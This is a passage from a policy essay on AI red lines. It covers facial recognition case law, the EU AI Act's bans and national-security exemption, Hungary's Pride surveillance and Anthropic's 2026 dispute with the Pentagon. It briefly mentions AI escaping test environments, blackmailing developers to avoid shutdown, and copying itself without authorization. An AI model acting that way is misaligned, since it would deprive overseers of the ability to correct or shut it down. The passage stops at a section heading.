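*Glukhin* supports the objection that courts weigh interests case by case, since the Court left the general question open. ARTICLE 19 warns campaigners that lawsuits can backfire, because a court may legitimize the technology by deciding that existing law already provides enough protection.

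The best reply is that legislators can do the balancing once, for a whole category of uses, and enact the result as a ban. A police officer would then have to obey the ban without doing any balancing. OHCHR takes this approach to social scoring.

San Francisco prohibited its departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and other American cities followed, including Boston and Berkeley. But ARTICLE 19 found that some cities later reversed their bans altogether, and that some bans exempted criminal investigations or missing-person cases. Exempting criminal investigations removes protection where a mistake can put an innocent person in jail.

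ARTICLE 19 wants to place the burden of proof on anyone seeking an exemption, who would have to show that the use passes the rights test, that a ban would harm public safety, and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same result. The standard would be demanding, but it brings back the case-by-case weighing that the ban was supposed to end. A government would have to justify each use of the technology, which human rights law already roughly requires.

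ARTICLE 19 makes a better argument against exemptions when it discusses missing children. To find one child with facial recognition, the police need cameras that can scan everyone who walks past, so an exemption for rare emergencies requires a mass surveillance system that is always ready. This argument will not persuade everybody, because a government could promise to switch the software on only during a search. The public would then depend on that promise, and in Moscow the police did not have to record their searches.

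Catastrophe thresholds require these judgments too, since the EU code leaves companies to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Someone also has to choose the number that makes a threshold look more objective, and there is no natural reason to count 50 deaths as a catastrophe but not 49.

### Acting before the harm

Almost four years passed between Glukhin's protest and the judgment. The Court awarded him €9,800 for the harm and €6,400 for his legal costs, but the cameras remained in place. The case is a strong example for critics who say that rights law acts too late. ARTICLE 19 observes that several bans and moratoriums on AI also came only after the authorities had deployed the technology and people had suffered. One cause is secrecy, because companies sometimes lend or donate systems to governments as trials, which in some countries allows officials to avoid the public scrutiny that a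 purchase would bring.

Courts can still stop a system, not only compensate one victim. OHCHR's report describes a Dutch ruling against software used to detect welfare fraud. The software let central and local authorities combine data on people's jobs, housing, education, benefits and health insurance, and they directed it at poor and minority neighborhoods. The court found that the system violated the right to privacy and banned it. This ruling supports the legal-basis claim better than *Glukhin* does, because it protected people who had never sued. However, it came after the authorities had started using the system.

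Human rights law also requires states to assess whether a measure is necessary and proportionate before they adopt it. ARTICLE 19 wants the law to require public bodies to announce any plan to use AI, so that people can object before a contract exists. In its 2021 report, OHCHR called for moratoriums on potentially high-risk technology while governments work out how to deal with the risks, and its 2026 recommendation on precaution takes the same approach.

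A moratorium is weaker than a red line because it can end. ARTICLE 19 thinks a moratorium can still be the better choice where officials would refuse to discuss a ban, because it gives campaigners time to show what the technology does. The larger weakness is that most of these early measures are recommendations, which a government can ignore much more easily than a court judgment. Courts enforce the law mainly in cases brought by people whose rights have already been violated.

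### Companies and unwilling states

Companies develop most AI systems, but human rights treaties apply to these companies mainly through national governments. Where governments do nothing, people depend on companies' own promises. Amazon and Microsoft committed to stop or pause some sales of facial recognition to American authorities. ARTICLE 19 replied that companies can withdraw such promises as quickly as they make them, and that it was unclear whether Amazon's and Microsoft's promises applied outside the United States.

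Indirect duties can still have real effects once a country puts them into its own law. In Brazil, a consumer organization sued ViaQuatro, a private company that runs a metro line in São Paulo, over its use of facial recognition. A civil court held that the company had breached data protection rules and infringed the right to privacy. Brazilian law bound the company, so the passengers did not need an international treaty to do so. ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* reports UN experts' finding that states are increasingly moving from voluntary guidelines on AI to binding laws. Where national law is weak, however, a company can still sell products that are banned elsewhere, so ARTICLE 19 wants bans to cover exports.

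Some governments do not accept the norms or the courts that apply them. Russia stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022 and ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The Court could still rule on Glukhin's case afterwards because the events had taken place before Russia left. Someone whom police identified at a protest in Moscow today could not bring a similar case to the Court.

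Wide ratification of treaties does not solve this. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) cites UN figures showing that every member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties and about 80 percent have ratified four or more. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting privacy and free expression. Russia has ratified it, but its police still arrested Glukhin.

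Red lines based on catastrophe face the same difficulty, as when China and the United States did not sign the Paris Declaration. The rights approach at least starts from existing treaties and courts. The judgment against Russia can still guide courts in the 46 countries that remain in the European human rights system, whereas campaigners for a catastrophe treaty must first persuade governments to negotiate one.

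### The right to life

Human rights law might also require governments to prevent a catastrophe, in which case campaigners would not have to choose between the two bases for red lines. Alexander and Simon argue for such a duty in a paper that is mainly about whether future AI systems could have rights of their own. They reason that international law protects everyone's life and that a state can violate that protection by failing to stop private killers. An AI system would probably count as another danger from outside the state, so governments would have a duty to protect people from it as individuals, as communities and as a species.

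Alexander and Simon describe this as an absolute right to protection, which overstates the law. They rely on *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a 1998 case in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil had killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. The family lost on this point because it could not show that the police should have known. They also cite the ban on genocide, which allows no exceptions. But genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so the ban would not cover an accident caused by a careless company.

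The same court's 2004 decision in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* is a closer comparison. Methane exploded at a garbage dump in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The court held that a state's duty to protect life includes regulating dangerous activities. A company that trains frontier models is more like the operator of that dump than a lone murderer. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant has also addressed catastrophic harm, stating in 2018 that using weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with the right to life.

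For AI, much would depend on what governments knew or should have known. In *HRC63*, his September 7 speech opening a session of the Human Rights Council, Türk (2026) said he shared the "concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity." He argued that AI is too powerful if it escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. After this warning from the UN's most senior human rights official, governments will find it harder to say they did not know about the risk, though they can still dispute that it is real and immediate. Catastrophe thresholds could be useful as evidence, because a test showing that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would help establish when a government should have acted.

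Türk called on the countries that host AI and those involved in its supply chains to agree on red lines with independent verification. In the same speech, he raised AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. He treated catastrophe and present harms as parts of one human rights agenda, which makes it hard to argue that taking extinction seriously means abandoning human rights. But he did not invoke the right to life, so the legal argument still rests mainly on scholars' work and older cases about other dangers.

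Even if courts accepted the argument, it would not necessarily produce red lines. A duty to take reasonable steps lets governments choose how to meet it, and a state might do so by licensing and inspecting AI companies without prohibiting anything.

Governments also invoke the protection of life to justify more surveillance. A state could, for example, order AI companies to scan every user's conversations for signs of a biological attack. The state's aim would be to prevent a catastrophe, but it would also be monitoring millions of people whom nobody suspects. Under human rights law, it would have to show that the scanning was necessary and proportionate, which Russia failed to show for its cameras.

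## The European bans and their national-security exemptions

The EU has enacted several of the bans that human-rights organizations ask for. Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited these practices throughout the EU since February 2, 2025, but Article 2(3) excludes military, defense and national-security uses from the entire Act. Critics argue that this exemption leaves the bans without force where they matter most.

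### What Article 5 prohibits

Several of the bans are fairly complete, and AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) lists them with examples. The Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities or that manipulates or deceives people into changing their behavior, such as a talking toy that encourages a child to do something dangerous. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. Social scoring is prohibited too, at least where the score is unrelated to the context the data came from. The ban on sexualized image tools joined this list in December 2026.

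The other bans have exceptions, mostly for the police. The Act prohibits predictive policing software that estimates a person's likelihood of committing a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The police may still use such software to support a human assessment of someone already linked to a crime by objective, verifiable facts. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties organization Statewatch, explains that officers may not search a large dataset for likely offenders, but they may profile a person they have already singled out. This rule is close to the UN human rights office's position on police forecasts.

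Nobody may use biometric categorization, the automatic sorting of people by their physical features, to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. The exception for law enforcement is badly worded. It could allow the police only to label and filter biometric data they already hold lawfully, or to categorize people more generally. Statewatch found that the Spanish version of the text supports the broader reading. The EU's data protection supervisor has warned against treating the exception as a general license.

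The Act prohibits emotion recognition only at work and in education, and even there it allows medical and safety uses. A border guard may therefore scan an asylum seeker for signs of lying, although an employer may not scan staff for signs of boredom. If the technology doesn't work, as ARTICLE 19 argues, it is hard to see why asylum seekers should get less protection than employees when they have more to lose.

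The bans restrict migration authorities the least. The ban on predicting crime does not cover predictions about immigration or asylum, and the ban on live facial recognition covers only law enforcement. In Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a coalition of rights groups concludes that none of the bans meaningfully applies to migration. The EU's large migration databases also have until the end of 2030 to meet the Act's other requirements.

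Finally, a European company may sell a banned system abroad, because the bans apply only to systems that are sold or used in the EU or whose output is used there. EU legislators treated social scoring as incompatible with human rights, but a company in Paris that could not sell a social scoring system to the city of Lyon could still sell it to a government outside Europe.

### When the police may scan faces live

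The Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life. They may also use it to find a person suspected of one of 16 types of crime, which include the broad category of environmental crime.

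A country must pass its own law allowing these exceptions before its police can use them. Otherwise, the full ban remains. The police must get authorization from a court or an independent authority, assess the effects on fundamental rights, and limit the time, the place and the people they are looking for. They must also notify the data protection authority of each use. In an emergency they may start without authorization but must request it within 24 hours, and if the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

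The conditions are demanding on paper, but according to Statewatch, the police register their systems in a non-public section of an EU database, and the data protection authorities that supervise them are short of money and staff. ARTICLE 19's objection to exemptions for cases of missing children also applies here.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not prohibit retrospective facial recognition, in which police run the software on recorded footage. They can use it on suspicion of any crime. The drafters assumed that the delay between recording and identification would reduce the harm, but the coalition behind Amnesty International's analysis disputes this. A protester loses as much anonymity when police identify them from footage two days later as when police identify them on the spot.

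### The same software for two buyers

Suppose a company sells software that checks faces on street cameras against a database of photographs as people walk past. A country's police force and its domestic intelligence service both buy the software and connect it to the cameras on the same square.

The ban prevents police from using facial recognition software to find people who have not paid their fines. They may use it to look for a murder suspect once their country has passed the necessary law and a court has agreed. If the intelligence service wants to find out whether foreign agents are meeting on the square, the Act does not apply. The service then needs no authorization, impact assessment or database entry under the Act, which also sets no limit on how many faces it may scan there or for how long.

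The exemption depends on what the software is used for, not on who uses it. A police force that uses it for national security is exempt, and so is a private company that runs it for that purpose on behalf of the police or an intelligence service. An intelligence service that used it to catch shoplifters would have to obey the ban.

| Use of the software | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police scan live for people with unpaid fines | The ban applies |
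| Police scan live for a suspect in one of the listed crimes | Legal if national law allows it and a court or independent authority agrees |
| Police search recorded footage for a suspect in any crime | No ban, but the rules for high-risk systems apply |
| Border guards scan live for immigration control | No ban, but the rules for high-risk systems apply |
| Intelligence service or police scan live for national security | The Act does not apply |

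The exemption covers only systems developed or used solely for military, defense or national-security purposes. This limit matters in practice because few police forces would buy a camera system and never use it for ordinary crime. A force that used the same system to search for both thieves and spies could not easily claim that the whole system was exempt.

A government can describe a climate protest as a threat to national security, and the coalition found no clear national procedures for checking that such a threat is real and serious enough. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the rights of civil-society groups, had already raised this problem in *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022), published on the website of the European Digital Rights (EDRi) network. It argued that developers cannot know whether a customer will use a system to investigate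 a drug gang or a bomb threat. Its main example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group developed for national security. Governments later used it in criminal investigations and to spy on ministers, journalists and dissidents.

An intelligence service can also use an exempt system to identify a protester and pass the name to the police, who then have a suspect without having used the software themselves. Police can get results from abroad too, because the Act exempts AI that foreign authorities and international organizations use in police cooperation, provided they offer "adequate safeguards" for people's rights. Statewatch gives the example of Interpol, which is building an analysis platform meant to include facial recognition. European forces could send it data and use the results at home, even if the same analysis would have broken the Act's rules in their own country.

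### How governments obtained the exemptions

In January 2025, days before the bans took effect, the journalists' collective Investigate Europe published *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an account of the negotiations based on more than 100 internal documents. Most of its evidence comes from minutes of closed-door meetings of the 27 member states' ambassadors. It reports that on November 18, 2022, the French representative said the exclusion of security and defense "must be maintained at all costs." France wanted the exclusion to cover every authority acting for national security, not only the military. At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position.

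The minutes also show why the bans have some of their gaps for the police. In October 2023 the Spanish ambassador called predictive policing an important tool, and a month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban. On biometric categorization, France wrote that the police must be able to search for people who display a religious or political belief, for instance by wearing a badge, if they are involved in violent extremism or pose a terrorist risk. France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries wanted a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition.

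Senior police officers also lobbied, through an informal group called the European Clearing Board. The group worked on the governments' position and, according to a document Statewatch obtained, achieved "important changes" on biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. The group had an interest in exaggerating its influence, but the final text does contain the kind of exceptions it wanted.

The stronger objection is to the secrecy of the negotiations, not to governments taking part, since they are one of the EU's two legislative bodies. French or Finnish voters could not find out what their government was asking for in time to object before the text was final. The minutes are good evidence of what the governments wanted but weaker evidence that the result was lopsided, because the European Parliament also won concessions, including the requirement for independent authorization. Maggiore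 and colleagues also conclude that the police may now "freely" target demonstrations if they have national-security concerns. Statewatch, which is also critical of the exemption, thinks the practice may be more complicated, because the EU and its members have long disagreed about whether EU law can regulate national security at all.

The diversion claim does not explain the national-security exemption, the largest gap in Europe's use-based red lines. ECNL was already objecting to such an exemption in the governments' draft in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before the extinction statement. Governments wanted to keep their surveillance powers, and probably would have even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

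### What the 2026 amendments changed

Governments continued to press for police powers after the bans took effect. In January 2026, 23 member states backed a letter asking the Commission to make sure its guidelines on the AI Act did not undermine law enforcement, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*. Ireland led the initiative, although it had opted out of several of the Act's rules on policing, including the ban on live facial recognition. In February the governments exchanged 226 pages of comments and amendments on the Commission's plan to simplify the Act. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* described the talks as an attempt to regain control over some of the Act's most sensitive points.

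The two changes most relevant to the prohibitions were the ban on sexualized image tools and the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems. Neither narrows Article 2(3), but the postponement weakens protection against the police. The Act classifies remote facial recognition as high-risk, so the safeguards for retrospective searches, which Article 5 does not prohibit, will take effect later. Until then, people the police identify from recordings depend on data protection law and the courts.

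### Facial recognition at Budapest Pride

Hungary was the first serious test of whether anyone would enforce the bans against a government. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government rushed three amendments through parliament. They allowed the police to ban any public event that violated a 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality and gender change to minors. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, attending a banned event became a petty offense with a fine of up to €500, and the authorities could use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offense.

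Attending a march is not among the serious crimes that justify live facial recognition under the AI Act. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that Hungary's facial recognition plan was illegal and would be the law's first big test. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported a more cautious reply from a Commission spokesperson, who said the plan's legality depended on whether the police identified people live or afterward.

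The Hungarian authorities maintained that their system fell outside the ban because it did not work in real time. Civil liberties groups called this misleading, because even a slightly delayed identification can influence what people do in a public place. The text of the Act favors the critics, since its definition of real-time identification includes short delays to prevent anyone from avoiding the ban by waiting a moment. But the definition does not specify how short the delay must be, and a police force that waited until the next day would probably escape the ban.

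The police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025, but more than 200,000 people marched anyway, by the organizers' count. Kárpáti's *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* summarizes a commentary from the news site EUobserver on what followed. Trucks with cameras for biometric identification stood along the route, but the authorities did not use their new powers. Because the crowd was so large, they took no action against people who had only attended, but they did pursue the organizers, including the mayor of Budapest. A few hundred marchers in a smaller city would not have had the protection of such numbers.

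In September 2025 the police banned the Pride march in one such city, Pécs. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) records that ECNL and two other organizations then asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, the procedure by which it can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. An earlier request for emergency measures had gone unanswered for some time, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Before the June 2026 march, the Commission was last reported to be "assessing the reply" from Hungary, according to the LGBTQ news site TrueQueer. More than a year after the law passed, the Commission had thus not publicly concluded whether the law violated the AI Act.

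Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and on May 29 the police announced that they would not ban that year's Budapest Pride march (Agence Europe, *Budapest Pride 2026 authorised*, 2026). The authorities also dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor for organizing a Pride march (Lavers, *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*, 2026). But the law behind the 2025 ban was still in force when the 2026 march took place (Czene, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, 2026).

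*Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026) reports that parliament repealed the 2021 provisions on portraying or promoting homosexuality on October 13, 2026. This appears to remove the grounds on which the police had banned Pride. Robson does not mention the facial recognition powers, and *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports that rights advocates still saw decisive gaps in the reform. The facial recognition powers cover every petty offense, so if they remain in force, a future government could use them against any protest it manages to ban.

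Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* notes that Hungary had not invoked the national-security exemption, but warns that it easily could. Critics often cite Hungary when they discuss the exemption, though the government relied on a different weakness, the line between live and retrospective identification, and on the Commission's slowness. A government can therefore openly challenge a red line without an exemption, as long as nobody enforces the ban against it.

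The Commission did win a ruling against Hungary by an older legal route. In April 2026 the Court of Justice found that the 2021 law violated EU law and a founding treaty's guarantee of human rights and equality. Spike mentions the judgment in his report on the 2026 march, *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride*. The case rested on general principles and not on any AI rule, which supports the argument that rights law still restrains a government when a specific ban fails, although the ruling took almost five years.

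### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. The treaty is also open to countries outside Europe. It requires governments to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but does not itself prohibit any specific practice.

The convention excludes national defense entirely. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights obligations. This wording is a little better than the EU's because the exemption itself mentions these duties. It may make little difference in practice, since the duties apply either way.

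The convention regulates companies less strictly than the AI Act does. It applies directly to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures." Each country would therefore decide for itself whether to adopt a ban like the EU's on scraping faces from the internet, which mainly affects private firms.

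The coalition behind Amnesty International's analysis blames the EU for setting a precedent that the convention followed. But the two texts took shape at about the same time, and many of the same governments negotiated both, so it is at least as likely that those governments wanted the same exemption in both. This explanation is more discouraging for anyone planning a global treaty on red lines, because it suggests that governments will ask for a security exemption in every forum.

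### The case for the exemption

Supporters of the exemption point out that the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, so a law telling intelligence services how to watch for spies might have exceeded the EU's powers. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), written by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, accepts that the exemption comes from this limit. But it argues that the treaty does not require a complete exclusion, because governments must still respect general principles of EU law such as proportionality.

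The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2020 and 2022, when it ruled on telecommunications companies that kept customers' data on national-security grounds. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that under these rulings such companies remain subject to EU law, and that a state must justify any appeal to national security, which courts must interpret narrowly. Vogiatzoglou concludes that Article 2(3) conflicts with the rulings.

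Defenders can cite the same rulings to show that the exemption is less dangerous than it looks. If a government called a climate march a security threat in order to scan the crowd, a court could reject the label, and the ban would then apply. This is a good answer to abuse of the exemption, but it doesn't help when the security purpose is genuine. If a court believes an intelligence service is looking for foreign agents, it can't apply the ban unless it strikes down part of Article 2(3). The rulings also concerned private companies, and a service that runs its own software might be harder to bring under EU law.

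Other law still applies in either case. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer and a strong critic of how states use algorithms, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Governments that invoke national security must also meet the necessity test of the European Convention on Human Rights. Facial recognition at a peaceful protest could therefore fail that test, as it did in Moscow, whether the police or an intelligence service operated the cameras.

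Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answers that such oversight usually begins after the violation. People from vulnerable groups are also less likely to complain or to trust that anyone will take their complaint seriously. Secret surveillance is even harder to challenge. Glukhin could at least infer from his arrest that cameras had identified him, but someone an intelligence service only watches may never have anything to take to court. A ban would protect such people without their having to complain, but the exemption removes that protection.

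The political defense of the exemption is that the AI Act might not have passed without it. The nine governments that supported the French position represent about 43 percent of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing over 35 percent can block most EU laws, so these nine could have stopped the Act if all of them had been willing. A source in the European Parliament described the fight over the exemption as one of the toughest and said, "we lost it." Negotiators were also short of time, because Spain, which chaired the governments' side, wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections and before Hungary took over the chair.

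This makes some exemption look unavoidable, but not necessarily one this broad. The nine supported the position in a meeting, but they may not have been willing to block the whole law over it, and the minutes do not record anyone testing how far they would go. The coalition proposed instead that governments could invoke national security in individual cases, subject to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Governments could still have acted against spies and terrorists, but someone would have had to check their reasons.

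### Where the bans still hold

The national-security exemption in Article 2(3) makes almost no difference to employers who want to read workers' emotions, companies that scrape faces or apps that undress people in photographs. The bans apply to all of them in full. The exemption matters more for the police, but the ordinary exceptions and the freedom to search recorded footage probably weaken the bans more often than it does. Police who have recorded footage and suspect a crime don't need to claim a threat to national security.

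The exemption claim is strongest for mass surveillance by intelligence services. They are among the few bodies able to watch a whole population in secret, and the AI Act sets no red lines for their national-security work. No publicly documented case shows an agency using Article 2(3) to do what Article 5 forbids. That proves little, given the secrecy, but it means the claim rests on the wording of the law and on past abuses such as those involving Pegasus. No court has ruled on Article 2(3), so it remains unclear how much the national-security exemption covers.

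National parliaments could fix much of this themselves. Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office, which coordinates the Act's implementation, said in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* that countries may adopt stricter rules than the Act's but not looser ones. Danes je nov dan has proposed such rules for Slovenia. They would require the government to define national security narrowly when it uses AI, list all public-sector AI systems in a public register, including those used for national security, and suspend any system that violates fundamental rights. A complete public register is unlikely, because no intelligence service will publish what its software can do. A confidential register open to judges and a parliamentary committee would be easier to obtain, and would still let outsiders check whether the service was using the software on the square to find spies or protesters.

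Bans on dangerous AI behavior would need the same fix. If a law prohibited systems that copy themselves without authorization but contained an exemption like Article 2(3), a defense ministry could still build one for its own use. Critics usually make this objection about surveillance, but it applies to any red line from which governments exempt their own security agencies.

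## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses

In the United States, a supplier rather than a legislature set a red line on security agencies' use of AI. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

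Anthropic is better known for warning about catastrophe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Scientific American asked whether a company founded to prevent an AI catastrophe could hold its ethical lines inside classified military networks. But the lines it risked billions of dollars to defend concerned what a government might do with models that already existed. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the diversion claim, at least for this company. Anthropic still drew both lines more narrowly than human-rights organizations would.

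### What the department demanded

The negotiations are unusually well documented because they ended in court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare." The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those restrictions were in force.

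In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

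Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department, its partners and other federal agencies. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

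Amodei refused on February 26. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values," as DW reported, and said AI was not yet reliable enough to run deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control.

### How the government responded

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to make the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He made the designation formal on March 3.

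Congress had created this power in 2010 to protect military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system, and the department's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples. The case for applying the law to Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He added that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

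Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the sabotage argument had lost most of its basis. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials had also continued to discuss joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model.

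The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on a narrower measure, the department's decision under a 2018 law to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. In April the judges declined to suspend the exclusion. They weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict," according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the exclusion two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk.

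On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree. As of early December, Lin's ruling blocked the wider punishment, but Anthropic remained excluded from the department's own systems.

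The outcome may matter little to the department. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models, and the department later said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other suppliers have more at stake. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply chain risk.

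The exemption claim does not quite fit this case, because there was no law to be exempt from. Officials instead invoked national security against the company that had asked for the limit. Judge Lin examined that justification and found retaliation, while the appeals court largely deferred to it. A European judge reviewing reliance on the AI Act's exemption would also have to choose between examining the justification and deferring to it.

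### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The department also had arrangements with Google and xAI. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" language in all such contracts, and he told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The order and the remark suggest that the rivals accepted the language Anthropic rejected, although Hegseth had an obvious interest in telling Amodei so.

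OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer." In a message to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He apologized after the message leaked. A technical safeguard could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract, because it could block a request that a contract can only forbid. Whether OpenAI's does depends on what it blocks and who can switch it off.

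Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to Clearinghouse's docket. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate among the people best placed to understand AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse." They thus treated a dispute about surveillance and weapons as important for preventing catastrophes too, because engineers who fear for their employer's contracts may keep quiet about either subject.

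### People the surveillance limit leaves out

Anthropic described its first limit in two ways with slightly different meanings. Its public statements refer to "mass domestic surveillance," while its terms for the department, as the California court describes them, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. Only the first wording clearly covers a Brazilian student in Texas, and only the second clearly covers an American living in Berlin.

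A Brazilian in Brazil has no protection under either. This was deliberate, since Anthropic said in its February 26 statement that it supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. It objected to mass surveillance at home as a threat to democracy. On that reasoning, nationality matters because a government that can track all its citizens can find and intimidate its opponents before an election, which it cannot do by reading foreigners' messages.

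Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that the United States has ratified, "no one" may be subjected to arbitrary interference with privacy. The US government has long maintained that the treaty does not bind it outside its own territory, a reading that UN human rights bodies reject. Even on the American reading, the treaty protects non-Americans inside the United States, such as the student in Texas, so a limit that covers only Americans falls short of it.

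This supports the legal-basis claim. A company that bases its limits on democratic values can reasonably apply them only to domestic surveillance, but a government applying the necessity and proportionality test would also have to justify scanning a foreign population's messages. That test would still allow a good deal of spying, such as intercepting the calls of a particular officer in a hostile army.

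The word "mass" is also open to interpretation. An agency that used Claude to build profiles of 40 protest organizers could say it was investigating individuals, even if Claude had to search millions of records to find them.

### Weapons with a person in the loop

The word "fully" excludes decision-support systems from the second limit. The military could still use Claude to analyze intelligence or suggest targets, even if an officer approved the suggestions without checking them. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines.

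This limit also differs from a red line in the strict sense. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on principle, but its main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude could not yet operate them reliably. Better models would weaken that objection. A campaigner who believes a machine should never decide to kill would still object to a weapon that made no mistakes, much as ARTICLE 19 objects to facial recognition however accurate it becomes.

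### What "all lawful uses" leaves open

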